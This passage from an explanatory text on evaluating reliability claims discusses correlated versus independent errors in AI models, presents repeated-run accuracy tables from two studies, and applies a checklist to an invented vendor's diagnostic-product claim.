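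Good products would also often fail a small test of this kind. A product that is right 95% of the time would have only a 23% chance of getting through 29 incidents without a mistake, and a 47% chance of making no more than three mistakes in 76 incidents. A vendor with a good product therefore has a reason to want a larger test.

### Being right every time

Many users ask the same kind of question repeatedly. A system that is right 95% of the time will be right five times running with a probability of

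0.95⁵ = 0.77,

if its errors are independent. If it always fails on the same 5% of questions, it will be right five times running on the other 95%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how far these two situations apply to 18 models from 2026. Their 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From those answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on every try:

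| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | Four tries at each of four variants, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points on one try to 29.4 points on the strictest measure.

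The last column requires 16 correct answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, its 97.8% accuracy on single answers would have given it a score of 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, in that column. It scored 92.4% because its mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Asking it the same question four times therefore revealed almost nothing, but changing the question slightly revealed much more. A tester should both repeat questions and vary them.

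People also made mistakes, with 90.8% of their answers correct on the original question from each group. Only eight of the 544 questions concern causal or counterfactual reasoning, so the study is useful here for its method, not as evidence about the forecast.

Leban, Saarinen and Sun provide repeated results for causal data analysis. They ran the CausalDS exam three times, and 34 of its tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong:

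| Model | Right in at least one run | Right in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.5 looks better than Claude Opus 4.8 in the first column and worse in the second, though by only two tasks. A company that counted a task as solved if any run succeeded could advertise 94% for GPT-5.5, but a customer who needed the right answer every time would get it on 71% of tasks. All four models date from 2026, and nobody appears to have published similar figures for the leading models of late 2025.

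### A checklist for a published claim

We need a few more details to judge the vendor's claim, and these are also invented. The vendor tested version 3.1 in November 2025, two months after putting it on sale. Its own engineers picked the 30 incidents from company records, which its developers had also used to build the product. They ran the system once on each incident and published only the total.

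| Check | What a good claim provides | The vendor's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version and date | The exact software, any language model inside it, and the test date | Partly met: it gives the version and date but doesn't identify any language model |
| Public availability | Proof that customers could use the same version by 31 December 2025 | Met: on sale since September |
| Unseen problems | Incidents that the developers had never seen | Not met: the developers had the same records |
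| Ablation | The score after testers remove information that the diagnosis needs | Missing |
| Simple baseline | The score of a basic rule on the same incidents | Missing |
| Repeated runs | Several runs of each incident, with small variations | Not met: one run each |
| Outside tester | Somebody with no stake in the result who picks the incidents and marks the answers | Not met: the vendor did both |
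| Published failures | Every incident and answer, including the wrong ones | Not met: three failures, no details |

The missing baseline could change what the score means. Suppose an outsider obtains the 30 incidents and tries the rule "blame whatever changed most recently", which gets 24 right. The product and the rule might disagree about only five incidents, with the product right on four and the rule right on one. If the two were equally good, the product would have a 19% chance (6/32) of winning at least four of the five. The claim would then be weak evidence that the product does more than check for recent changes.

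Some failures are more serious than others. A product that answered "cannot tell" in three difficult cases would be safer to use than one that confidently blamed the wrong service. If all three failures involved two simultaneous faults, a customer would also know when not to trust the product.

The vendor could fix most of these problems with one new trial. It would give version 3.1 to an outside tester, who would collect at least 76 new incidents from customers the developers had never worked with. The tester would run the product and the simple rule on all of them, repeat the runs with small variations, remove key measurements in some, and publish every answer. At least 73 correct diagnoses out of 76 on the first run would support a claim of 90% reliability. The trial could take place in 2026 and still count towards the forecast, as long as nobody had updated the software since December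 2025.
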